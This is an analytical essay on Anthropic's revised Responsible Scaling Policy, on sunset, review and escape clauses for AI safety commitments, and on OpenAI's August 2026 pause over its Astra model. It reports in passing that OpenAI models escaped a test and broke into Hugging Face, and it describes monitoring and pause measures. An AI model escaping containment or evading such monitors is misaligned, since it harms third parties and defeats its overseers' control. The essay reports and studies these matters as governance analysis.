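People who argue about version 3.0 are often answering different questions. A policy can be an improvement and still break a promise, and even when a company is right to break a promise, people may trust its later promises less.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the old policy was workable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote the longest criticism in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had said for years that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed hackers, and that it would have to either wreck itself or drastically change its commitments. He says Anthropic employees dismissed this at the time, and some told him he did not understand computer security. Karnofsky now agrees that the security goal was out of reach.

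They disagree about what should have replaced it. Habryka wants people in AI safety to give up on conditional commitments and press governments for measures that slow AI down directly, such as legal liability or limits on data centers. Karnofsky replies that governments have shown even less interest in slowing AI down.

Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could also have kept the old text until it needed the escape clause that METR had proposed in 2023, under which a company openly declares that it is continuing despite the danger. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been wrong, but he doubts the declaration would have alarmed anyone. His case that version 2.2 needed replacing is therefore more convincing than his case that version 3.0 was the best replacement.

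Holton's distinction between changing one's mind and giving in to temptation also helps in judging Anthropic's reasons for the change. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of the policy that a collective action problem drove it. If a cautious company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But everyone involved knew about this danger in 2023, and METR discussed it when it proposed scaling policies. If outsiders valued the commitment to pause because they expected competition to tempt Anthropic, competition is a poor reason for dropping it. This counts against Anthropic less than it might, because the policy had always warned that other developers' behavior could matter.

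Karnofsky puts design flaws first and says the poor outlook for regulation was already known. The grey zone and the pressure on risk assessments are better reasons by Holton's standard, because Anthropic learned about them by running the policy. Karnofsky believes both his account and the company's are honest, but the official explanation relies on the reason that outsiders had most cause to distrust.

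Events in November 2026 gave a first test of his claim that a company will assess risk more honestly when the answer has milder consequences for it. The test involved Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is met if AI's contribution to research roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. The company had revised this definition twice since February. In April it specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI tools speed up the work but overall progress is steady or slowing. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet, though Anthropic described the first as mostly a clarification and said the threshold had been difficult to define precisely.

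In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR, which had seen the private version of the report, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

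On November 10, five days after that review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A similar finding under version 2.2 would probably have required a pause. The evidence was still ambiguous, so Anthropic could easily have stayed silent. This gives some support to Karnofsky's argument.

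The support is limited because Anthropic made the declaration in an amended share prospectus, and a company has legal reasons to be candid with investors whatever its safety policy requires. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also did not say in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

The declaration's consequences were also uncertain, and Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating them. Version 3.4 requires an outside review when a model crosses the threshold, but a day before the filing, Anthropic had said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. The new policy may have made it easier to admit that the threshold had arrived, but that admission also obliges Anthropic to do much less than the old policy would have.

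### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky concedes that many people thought Anthropic had bound itself to its scaling policy, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. He says this was never accurate, because the company could always revise the policy, but he holds Anthropic responsible for the impression.

Habryka describes how some people got that impression. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company's future decisions. When he accused Anthropic of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise about not advancing AI capabilities, employees almost always answered that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. At most, they said that Anthropic might adjust the policy as it learned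 what worked. He does not remember anyone saying that Anthropic would keep the policy only if other companies adopted similar ones. He considers the switch from commitments to goals a meaningful breach of promise, even though the text always allowed revision.

Habryka's main evidence is a 2023 conversation with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. A skeptic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger had defended it by pointing to the conditions in the text. When Habryka brought this up in 2026, Hubinger said he did not understand what it was supposed to prove. He said he had been explaining the policy as written, which was clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate matter. He added that he had always expected scaling policies to work mainly by becoming regulation. Since he now considered that extremely unlikely,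 he agreed that people should put less faith in them.

Habryka replied by comparing the scaling policy to a website's privacy policy. A user worries that the website might pass private messages to third parties, and the owner scolds the user for not having read the privacy policy, which forbids this. A week later, the owner invokes a clause that allows changes to the policy and sends the messages out. The owner described the text accurately, but the user wanted to know what would happen to the messages. Habryka argues that a company likewise has not committed itself to pausing under certain conditions if it can change the conditions whenever it likes. He also points out that the terms of a prediction market he and Hubinger once set up on the subject made no exception for a change of policy.

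Anthropic did not violate the policy by adopting version 3.0, so it broke no promise if the written policy was the only one it had made. It changed the text openly, before it had declared any model to be over one of the higher thresholds, and the new text applied to every later case.

But people also make promises in conversation. If several employees tell someone to hold Anthropic to its thresholds, that person can reasonably expect the thresholds to survive the first serious conflict with the company's plans. The employees may have believed what they said, and may have had no authority to promise it. Habryka excuses Karnofsky, whose comments to him had been consistent, and blames others at the company. If his account of those conversations is accurate, Anthropic broke a promise to the people who heard such assurances, though not to those who had only read the policy carefully.

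### What is the next promise worth?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it was not going to keep its commitments. He thought the admission was right, but that Anthropic had still broken promises people relied on and made it harder for other companies and governments to trust it and coordinate with it. In his view, Anthropic would have to face the consequences.

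A revision can damage trust even when it is correct, because outsiders cannot see why a company made it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a company revises its rules only for good reasons, and a 40 percent chance that it revises them whenever they become burdensome. If the first kind of company would have a 50 percent chance of making a particular revision and the second kind a 90 percent chance, seeing the revision should lower the observer's estimate that the company is principled from 60 percent to about 45 percent. The estimate should fall even if the revision was right, because an unprincipled company would have been more likely to make it.

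A company can repair some of this damage by giving public reasons that an unprincipled company would have found hard to produce. Karnofsky's long explanation, in which he admits his own mistakes, probably helps. But a company with clever employees can write a good argument for almost anything, so observers should give more weight to actions that require a sacrifice from it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made roughly that argument in October 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies to promote AI safety, had cited the end of the unilateral commitments as one reason he doubted Anthropic. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He also said Anthropic had supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, put strong biological safeguards on its models and done other things that hurt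 it commercially. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost the company a lot.

Such a record is evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but a rival or a government can't learn from it what Anthropic will do when a particular model reaches a particular threshold. They might need to know that before agreeing to slow down themselves. The old policy seemed to provide this information. In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz wrote that he would normally have paid closer attention to the policy's exact wording, but he saw less point in doing so now because the new version was built around flexibility and Anthropic could change it at any time.

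The people who relied on the old policy have already lost something, though it is hard to say how much. Some critics mention career decisions. Habryka describes people who supported racing China because they believed Anthropic could protect its models from Chinese hackers. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how unrealistic this was. But another commenter, who had discussed AI security with funders and policy groups, had never heard anyone cite Anthropic's policy as a reason for their plans.

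Habryka's larger claim is that about 60 percent of the talent and funding in AI safety moved toward testing models and writing conditional commitments. Someone from METR replied that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time technical safety jobs, then softened the statement after another commenter named more than a dozen people with earlier ties to the field. Karnofsky also disputed the larger claim, saying that the emphasis on testing began before scaling policies and that testing has other uses. Much of that work would therefore have gone ahead anyway, and only part of it counts as a downside of relying on the policy.

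Anthropic could have reduced these drawbacks by giving people more warning. Karnofsky spent about a year persuading his colleagues, and some outsiders saw previews, but the public version came out on the day it took effect. Version 2.2, published three months after he began, still described the policy as a public commitment. Anthropic still promises only to publish each new version on or before the date it takes effect. Karnofsky considered the change urgent, so he might have resisted a long delay. But a draft published a few months earlier would have let people who were counting on the pause object or adjust their plans.

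## The case for rules that expire: sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

If Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy had included an end date, people relying on it would have known long in advance when to expect a decision. Critics would also have had less reason to suspect the company had picked a convenient moment.

A fixed review date also helps people resist temptation. The researcher who wrote "I will not do capabilities work" in 2022 could have promised to reconsider every January. An attractive offer might still arrive in January, but she could not move the date to suit it. In other months she could turn offers down without reopening the question, because she would know when she would next consider it.

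### Who has to make the argument

Under a sunset clause, a rule ends on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. Under a review clause, someone must re-examine the rule by that date, but it stays in force meanwhile. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) treats the two as a single policy instrument. Both can involve the same people looking at the same evidence, but they lead to different results when those people disagree or never meet. If a board of six needs four votes to act and splits three to three over a safety rule, the rule ends under a sunset clause but stays in force under a review clause.

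Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that because a legislature can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one, the two differ only in their default. The default matters a great deal because passing anything is hard, and blocking a repeal is almost always easier than passing a new law. An individual revising her own rule needs no votes, but she does need time to think and the nerve to tell colleagues that she has changed her mind. If she keeps putting that off, the rule continues or lapses according to its default.

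The argument for rules that expire is old. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to debate the army regularly in front of voters. Thomas Jefferson thought every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that lobbying before each expiry would bring instability.

### Which default suits which rule

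Someone choosing between a sunset clause and a scheduled review can ask whether letting a good rule lapse or keeping a bad one would do more harm, and which of those mistakes they could undo.

A review clause is fairly clearly better than a sunset clause for a rule against publishing hazardous ideas. If the rule lapses by mistake and someone posts an idea, nobody can take it back, whereas keeping the rule slightly too long delays publication by a few months.

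A rule against engaging with governments is closer to the opposite case, which favors a sunset clause. If the rule expires too soon, a researcher has some unproductive meetings and can stop having them, although a clumsy public campaign would do more lasting damage to her reputation. But if the rule stays in force too long, she may miss the months in which a legislature writes its first serious AI law.

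A rule against capabilities work is harder to classify. A researcher who takes a capabilities job can resign later, but she cannot withdraw the software she wrote there. If she turns down a job where she would have done good, she cannot recover the years she missed. She could split the rule, putting a review clause on her refusal to work on the largest models and a sunset clause on the parts she is less sure about, such as her refusal to join companies well behind the frontier.

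Companies should generally use review clauses rather than sunset clauses for their safeguards, so that a security standard doesn't lapse because the board didn't renew it in time. Sunset clauses are better suited to restrictions adopted in a hurry. According to Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), legislators often put them in COVID-19 laws so that the restrictions would last no longer than necessary. A company that forbids its staff to discuss a security incident could likewise set a date for the ban to end.

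Gersen would go further and favor temporary laws by default whenever a risk is new. First judgments about new risks are often wrong, and the public tends to overreact to vivid ones, so an expiry date lets a legislature act now and decide again when people are calmer. He concedes that people may also have worried too little before the risk became visible. That matters for AI, where people may be calm at the renewal date only because they have got used to alarming models. A sunset clause would then remove a protection they still need.

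### How long the interval should be

If a rule's premise has a 30 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of lasting two years. Someone who reviews the rule every two years will therefore find a failed premise 51 percent of the time, and may have been following a pointless rule for much of those two years.

More frequent reviews carry a different risk, because each one is another chance to talk oneself into wrongly loosening a rule. Suppose each review has a 5 percent chance of ending in that mistake. Over three years, the chance of making it at least once is 14 percent with yearly reviews (1 − 0.95³) and 46 percent with quarterly reviews (1 − 0.95¹²).

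| Interval | Chance the premise fails between reviews | Typical delay in noticing | Chance of at least one bad loosening in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 9% | Six weeks | 46% |
| Six months | 16% | Three months | 26% |
| One year | 30% | Six months | 14% |

On these numbers, someone who moves from yearly to quarterly reviews notices a failed premise about four and a half months sooner, but more than triples the chance of wrongly loosening a rule. Yearly reviews look better unless noticing sooner is very valuable.

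The result depends on both guesses. If the premise has a 60 percent chance of failing each year, which is plausible for a claim about what AI models can't do, it has a 37 percent chance of failing within even a six-month interval. The 5 percent may also vary. A quarterly review with nothing new to discuss might be harmless, or the reviewers might look for something to change to justify the meeting. They could reverse a bad loosening at the next review, but they often won't if Yudkowsky is right that people who argue their way out of rules always move toward leniency.

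Someone who holds a rule can avoid some of this tradeoff by separating checks on the rule from decisions to loosen it. She could check every three months whether the rule's premise still holds and tighten the rule whenever she likes, but loosen it only once a year. She would then learn about changes quickly and have only three chances in three years to loosen the rule wrongly, which is the mistake she is most prone to.

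### The record of expiring laws

American states have tried sunset clauses on a large scale. Colorado adopted the first state sunset law in 1976, and half the states soon had one, hoping to get rid of agencies that no longer served a purpose. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) covers 505 reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014. The states ended 104 (21 percent) of the boards or laws they reviewed. Ohio, which reviews an unusually large number of small boards and ad hoc committees, accounts for 79 of the 104. The other ten states ended about 11 percent of those they reviewed. Alaska renewed all 17 of the boards it reviewed, and Connecticut all 12.

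Reviews can be useful even if they lead to few terminations. Most of the boards may have deserved to continue, and legislators often changed a board when they renewed it. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 reports, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes or recommendations, five without, two abolitions and one deferred decision. A termination can also change less than it seems to. Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated hair removal by electric current, but gave the work to a new committee under the nursing board.

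It is unclear whether the reviews were worth the effort. A single review can take several thousand hours of work. A Nevada study estimated that Texas saved about $784 million over 27 years from reviews that cost about $29 million. But Jonathan Waller, whose dissertation Baugus and Bose cite, found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Baugus and Bose suggest that both findings could be right if the states that adopted sunset laws had been more wasteful and then caught up with the rest. Five states have repealed their sunset laws. Gersen cites the judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought reviewers had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway.

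Congress used sunset clauses in a much more contentious law, the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 206 allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and section 215 let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. Both were due to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions before the two sections expired in March 2020. One extension lasted about five weeks, and others lasted only a few months.

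The renewals did produce some changes. In 2006 Congress required the government to give facts showing that the records it wanted were relevant. In 2015, after letting the sections lapse for a day, it placed new limits on surveillance. But the pressure for those limits came from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, which revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. By then Congress had extended the section six times without a public debate about that program. Scheduled reviews work poorly when the people who could object don't know how the rule is being used.

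A more recent lapse shows that a rule's expiry may reveal little about its merits. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, expired on June 12, 2026. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes a deadlock, although few people wanted section 702 to end. Some Republicans insisted on warrants for searches of Americans' information, Democrats objected to the acting intelligence chief, and President Trump demanded an unrelated election bill in return. The collection continued because a court had approved the program in March for another year. The fixed date also did not stop supporters from looking for a favorable moment to revive the law. By November, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, they hoped to do so through the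 annual defense bill, although the new Democratic majority would probably have reformed it.

A researcher can similarly let a personal rule lapse by forgetting to renew it, without learning whether she should have kept it. She may also keep following it out of habit. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can likewise affect behavior even after they expire.

### What legal scholars conclude

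Legal scholars disagree about how much expiring laws help. Gersen thinks they let later legislators use better information and should make lobbyists more honest, because a legislature can punish a misleading lobbyist when the law comes up for renewal. He tested this against the federal terrorism insurance program of 2002, which had a three-year term. Insurers told Congress that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure, although natural disasters had also needed government support for decades. Gersen admits the insurers' claim is "something of an embarrassment" for his theory. In 2005 Congress renewed the program, raised the losses needed to trigger it and set another end date.

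Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers more information or flexibility. Another objection is that people can't plan around a law that may soon disappear. Fernandes Da Silva Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, replies that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, and that keeping them in step gives people enough certainty in the long run. In a separate article on innovations such as Uber and driverless cars, Ranchordas argues that regulators should sometimes wait for more information before making even a temporary rule. That advice is riskier for AI, where an early mistake may be hard to reverse.

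Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recommends sunset clauses for AI laws but warns that legislators may use the promise of a later review to win over opponents, then make the law permanent after a weak evaluation. He also reports that nine agencies changed very little in scheduled reviews of more than 1,300 federal regulations between 2001 and 2006, while a later study of such reviews at 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or eliminated text 90 percent of the time. Both sets of reviews were scheduled, so something other than having a date must matter more. Frazier wants legislators to set criteria in advance and have independent researchers apply them. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) examines another option, which is to tie expiry to a condition instead of a date.

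### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists ran one of the best-known scheduled reviews in science. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried about experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They wanted the pause to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

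About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that scientists should still not attempt the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were strict at first, requiring special laboratories for riskier work and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the lab.

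Evidence then indicated that the risks were lower than people had feared. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. DNA from a mouse virus became much less able to infect mice when researchers put it into bacteria. The institutes relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s.

The pause had no expiry date, so it worked more like a rule with a review clause. If the Asilomar meeting had not taken place, the letter's request would still have stood. The scientists had an interest in resuming their experiments, but they first replaced the pause with strict rules, and the later loosening drew on experiments that other laboratories could repeat. The scientists also depended heavily on public funding, which made the guidelines easier to enforce.

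AI developers would find this harder to copy. A finding about *E. coli* in 1977 was still true of the same strain in 1980, but a safety test of an AI model may apply to a system its developer has already replaced. Developers could still copy the order of events: a short pause, a meeting on a known date, then strict rules loosened only as evidence arrives.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried something similar in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fluent paragraphs. The company feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a small version and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. It released a larger version in May. In August, on schedule, it published a report and a version about half the size of the full model. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen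 no strong evidence of misuse.

A review clause was the right choice here because OpenAI could always release the model later but could not recall it once it was out. Outsiders could also hold the company to the promised date. Releasing the model in stages let OpenAI watch what people did with each version before deciding on the next.

OpenAI gathered only limited evidence while it held back the full GPT-2. Low misuse of a weak model over a few months is poor evidence of what people would do with a stronger one over several years. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own model of about the same size as the full GPT-2, so by November OpenAI had much less reason to withhold its version. Six months was about the right interval in this case, since a two-year wait would have kept the model withheld long after others had released an equivalent.

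### Restating a decision every six months

Working at an AI company is also a standing decision, and employees may go years without revisiting it. The blogger lovkush describes discussing this with an Anthropic capabilities researcher at a house party. lovkush first suggested that lab employees publish their red lines, the things that would make them quit. The researcher replied that this would probably become "a checkbox exercise," with people copying a standard statement that had no consequences.

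lovkush then proposed a shorter statement, which employees would publish every six months, that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of their job and had decided to stay or leave. They could copy this too, but lovkush guessed that most people would not publicly claim to have reflected when they hadn't. With red lines, by contrast, someone can post a list honestly and change their mind when the time comes. The idea eventually turned into a private conversation every six months, on whatever terms the employee wanted. The researcher worried that it would feel like an inquisition, and the two parted without exchanging contact details. lovkush admits to remembering the evening poorly.

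The checkbox objection is serious. Alaska's 17 renewals out of 17 came from professional auditors, and an employee reviewing her own salary is less independent than they were. If nearly everyone announces that they are staying, outsiders can't tell who has thought about it. The exercise might still help the employee, especially if she also has to name something that has changed since her last statement and something that would have made her leave, since those answers are harder to copy.

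lovkush's proposal is a review clause, because an employee who writes nothing keeps her job. In a sunset version, she would tell two friends that she will resign on June 30 unless she has explained to them by then why she should stay. Few people would agree to this, and those who did might write almost anything to avoid losing their income by accident. A private conversation with someone who asks good questions seems more likely to change a decision.

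### A sunset clause for one researcher

Suppose a researcher decides in December 2026 to keep away from governments for now. A sunset clause suits her rule because a wrongful lapse would be fairly easy to reverse. She should record her reasons, so that she has something to test later, and require a written argument for renewal, so that she can't renew out of habit. A friend's reminder would guard against a lapse through forgetfulness. She might write:

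> I will not advise or lobby any government about AI, because I expect officials to misunderstand my advice and AI researchers to stop trusting me if I lobby. This rule ends on December 5, 2027. I can renew it for one year at a time if, before it ends, I write down how each of those reasons has changed since December 2026 and send this to Maria. She will remind me a month before the rule ends. If I have an open offer of a government job or grant when the rule would end, the rule continues until three months after that offer closes. Before the end date, I may make the rule stricter but not looser. If it ends, I will tell the colleagues who know about it before I contact any official.

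## The case for stating in advance what would change a rule: triggers and escape clauses

The researcher who decided to keep away from governments until December 5, 2027 must reconsider that decision on that date, even if nothing relevant has happened. If a legislature starts writing its first serious AI law in March 2027, she may spend nine months following a rule that no longer makes sense. She could instead write down now which events would change the rule.

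A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that obliges someone to review a rule or changes what the rule requires. For example, someone might write, "If a legislative committee asks me to testify, I will review this rule within a week." An escape clause names conditions under which someone may, but need not, set a rule aside, and it often states what they must do in return. An example is "I may advise a government in an emergency, provided I publish what I told it."

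Nobody can dispute whether an expiry date has arrived, but people can argue for months about whether a trigger has been met. The advantage of a trigger is that it can prompt a revision in the same week that circumstances change, and it can tighten a rule as easily as loosen it. A trigger is better when the rule depends on a premise that somebody could see failing, but if the person setting the rule can't say what evidence would matter, she should choose an expiry date.

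### Plans that name their own assumptions

People who plan flood defenses also have to make decisions without good forecasts. In *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001), Walker, Rahman and Cave proposed that planners choose a policy that looks good now and write down the assumptions it depends on. For each assumption that might fail, the planners pick a signpost to monitor and a value at which they will act. They also prepare the response, which may be a small correction or a review of the whole plan.

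Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) developed the idea in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a paper on water management. They ask what conditions would make each measure stop meeting its goals, and map the other measures planners could then switch to.

Planners must act before a measure fails, because replacing it takes time. Suppose a dike is adequate until the sea has risen 50 centimeters, and a higher one takes ten years to build. Construction has to start by the time the sea has risen 30 centimeters if it is rising 2 centimeters a year, and by 10 centimeters if it is rising 4 centimeters a year. Likewise, an AI company that needs six months to build a safeguard can't rely on a warning sign that appears four months before the danger.

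The researcher could treat her own rules in this way:

| Rule | Assumption | Event that would count against it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities work | One more engineer speeds up AI | An outside study finds that AI systems do nearly all the engineering at leading companies | Review the rule within a month |
| Keep a hazardous idea private | Few other people know it | Another group publishes the idea | Discuss the published part and keep the rest private |
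| Keep away from governments | Officials misunderstand technical advice | An official report uses a colleague's advice accurately | Accept one invitation, then review the rule |

Someone else could check whether each of these events has happened, and she can't bring them about just by wanting a job. "I will reconsider if my rule becomes obsolete" would be useless as a trigger, because she would have to judge the whole question again to know whether the rule was obsolete.

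Like a fixed review date, a trigger helps her resist temptation, because an attractive offer alone is no reason to reopen the rule. That protection weakens when the trigger needs interpretation. A comment under Manheim's *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, an essay about proposed limits on AI, describes how Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level research. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could probably replace an entry-level colleague within three months. Eleven said no, and five said yes or probably. Anthropic then questioned only the five again. The second round could therefore only move the result toward "no," even if everyone was honest. Anthropic could have avoided this by deciding beforehand how many positive answers would be enough and whom to question again.

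### A price for setting a rule aside

Triggers work only for events that somebody thought of. An escape clause can cover surprises too, but the holder of the rule will be tempted to treat every inconvenience as a surprise. One remedy is to attach a penalty to using the clause.

Susanne Lohmann modeled an escape clause for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government that has promised low inflation is later tempted to allow more, because unexpected inflation can briefly raise employment. It can hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker will do too little to help in a severe economic shock. In Lohmann's model, the government can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times an override isn't worth the penalty, so the banker acts independently. In an extreme shock it would be worth it, and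 the banker, knowing this, gives way just enough to prevent an override. The best penalty is above zero, so that the promise still means something, but finite, so that the government can respond to a disaster.

A simplified version shows how a penalty can correct for bias. Suppose a man always overestimates the gain from dropping a rule by 20 units, and dropping it carries a penalty of 20 units. If the true gain is −5, he sees a gain of 15, which is less than the penalty, so he keeps the rule. If the true gain is 10, he sees a gain of 30, so he drops it. Because the penalty equals his bias, he drops the rule exactly when the true gain is above zero.

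He makes the right choice both times without recognizing his own bias. He only has to decide beforehand what he must give up to change the rule. People who refuse to reopen a rule under pressure also protect themselves from bad arguments, but they miss the change worth 10.

The 20 units he gives up should benefit someone else. If he destroyed them, a change worth 10 units would leave the world 10 units worse off. Donating money to charity is therefore better than burning it, and publishing an explanation that helps others is better than undergoing a ritual humiliation.

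The scheme fails if he misjudges his bias. In the next table, the price stays at 20, and the numbers in brackets show how large the gain looks to him.

| True gain from dropping the rule | Bias of 5 | Bias of 20 | Bias of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Keeps it (−10) | Keeps it (5) | Drops it (25) |
| −5 | Keeps it (0) | Keeps it (15) | Drops it (35) |
| 10 | Keeps it (15) | Drops it (30) | Drops it (50) |
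| 30 | Drops it (35) | Drops it (50) | Drops it (70) |

With a bias of 40, he accepts any change worth more than −20. With a bias of 5, he turns down good changes worth 15 or less. His bias probably also grows with the temptation, so a threshold that suits an ordinary offer will be too low for a very tempting one.

The researcher could deal with this by linking the price to the offer. If a capabilities job would raise her salary from $150,000 to $600,000, she could promise to give away the extra $450,000 each year. That would remove much of the temptation instead of trying to outweigh it, although the job would still bring prestige and interesting colleagues.

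The scheme also fails if the man has an easier way around the rule. Suppose he loses 20 by revising the rule openly, but only 3, in embarrassment, by quietly reinterpreting it. The change worth −5 still looks to him like a gain of 15, so he reinterprets the rule and goes ahead. He will now accept any change worth more than −17. A company can also replace the whole document, including the escape clause. Anthropic did this in February 2026, partly because Karnofsky thought the old text was already distorting the company's work. A penalty for exceptions therefore does little unless reinterpreting or repealing the rule carries a similar penalty.

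### Three escape clauses for AI companies

METR, Anthropic and OpenAI have each written an escape clause for the case where a careful company would have to stop while a careless rival went ahead. METR offered its wording in 2023 as a model for other organizations. Anthropic's clause is in section 7.1.7 of version 2 of its scaling policy, next to the procedure for changing the policy. OpenAI's is in the marginal risk section of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capabilities that worry the company and the safeguards each requires.

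| | METR's model language | Anthropic's version 2 | OpenAI's April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Less careful developers would go ahead anyway | A rival has crossed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | A rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Who decides | The company | Anthropic, whose board approves policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses |
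| What the company must disclose | That it is continuing despite the danger | The overall risk from AI, including its own systems | That it is changing its safeguards, with evidence that they are still stricter than the rival's |
| What it costs | Public alarm and embarrassment | A serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate | Keeping safeguards stricter than the rival's |

Small differences in wording affect how easily a company can invoke such a clause. Anthropic could act on a prediction that a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has already done so, which is harder, especially if the rival keeps its strongest models private. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic assumed this in its clause, reasoning that it would add little to the risk once a rival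 had created most of it.

OpenAI's clause is also the only one of the three that sets a minimum level of safeguards. If several companies adopted it, each could lower its safeguards only until they were slightly better than those of the least careful developer. That minimum would still be very low if that developer did almost nothing. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger and campaign for regulation, but did not say how far its own safeguards could fall.

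None of the clauses imposes a penalty close to the one Lohmann describes. Anthropic already supported some regulation, and a company isn't deterred by having to do what it would have done anyway. A public declaration might hurt a company if it frightened customers or governments, but Karnofsky doubted that one would alarm anybody. OpenAI's floor would burden the company only if the rival's safeguards were fairly good.

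In every case the company also decides for itself whether the condition holds. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but under OpenAI's rules its leaders can decide without the group, and the group cannot block them by delaying. The board of directors can reverse the leaders' decision.

### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI's framework faced a test in August 2026, when one of the company's own models approached a threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance.

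The 2025 framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has two levels. At the "High" level a model needs strong safeguards before release, and at the "Critical" level it needs them during development as well. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level.

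OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

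Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause covered its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety.

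Astra's threshold was only one cause of OpenAI's two-week pause. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later explained that the pause followed that break-in. The framework called for OpenAI to review its safeguards if they seemed not to be working, but did not list such a break-in as a reason to stop training. The company therefore paused partly because of an event that its triggers had not covered, which is a reason to have triggers for incidents as well as for capabilities.

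OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. If the monitors detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

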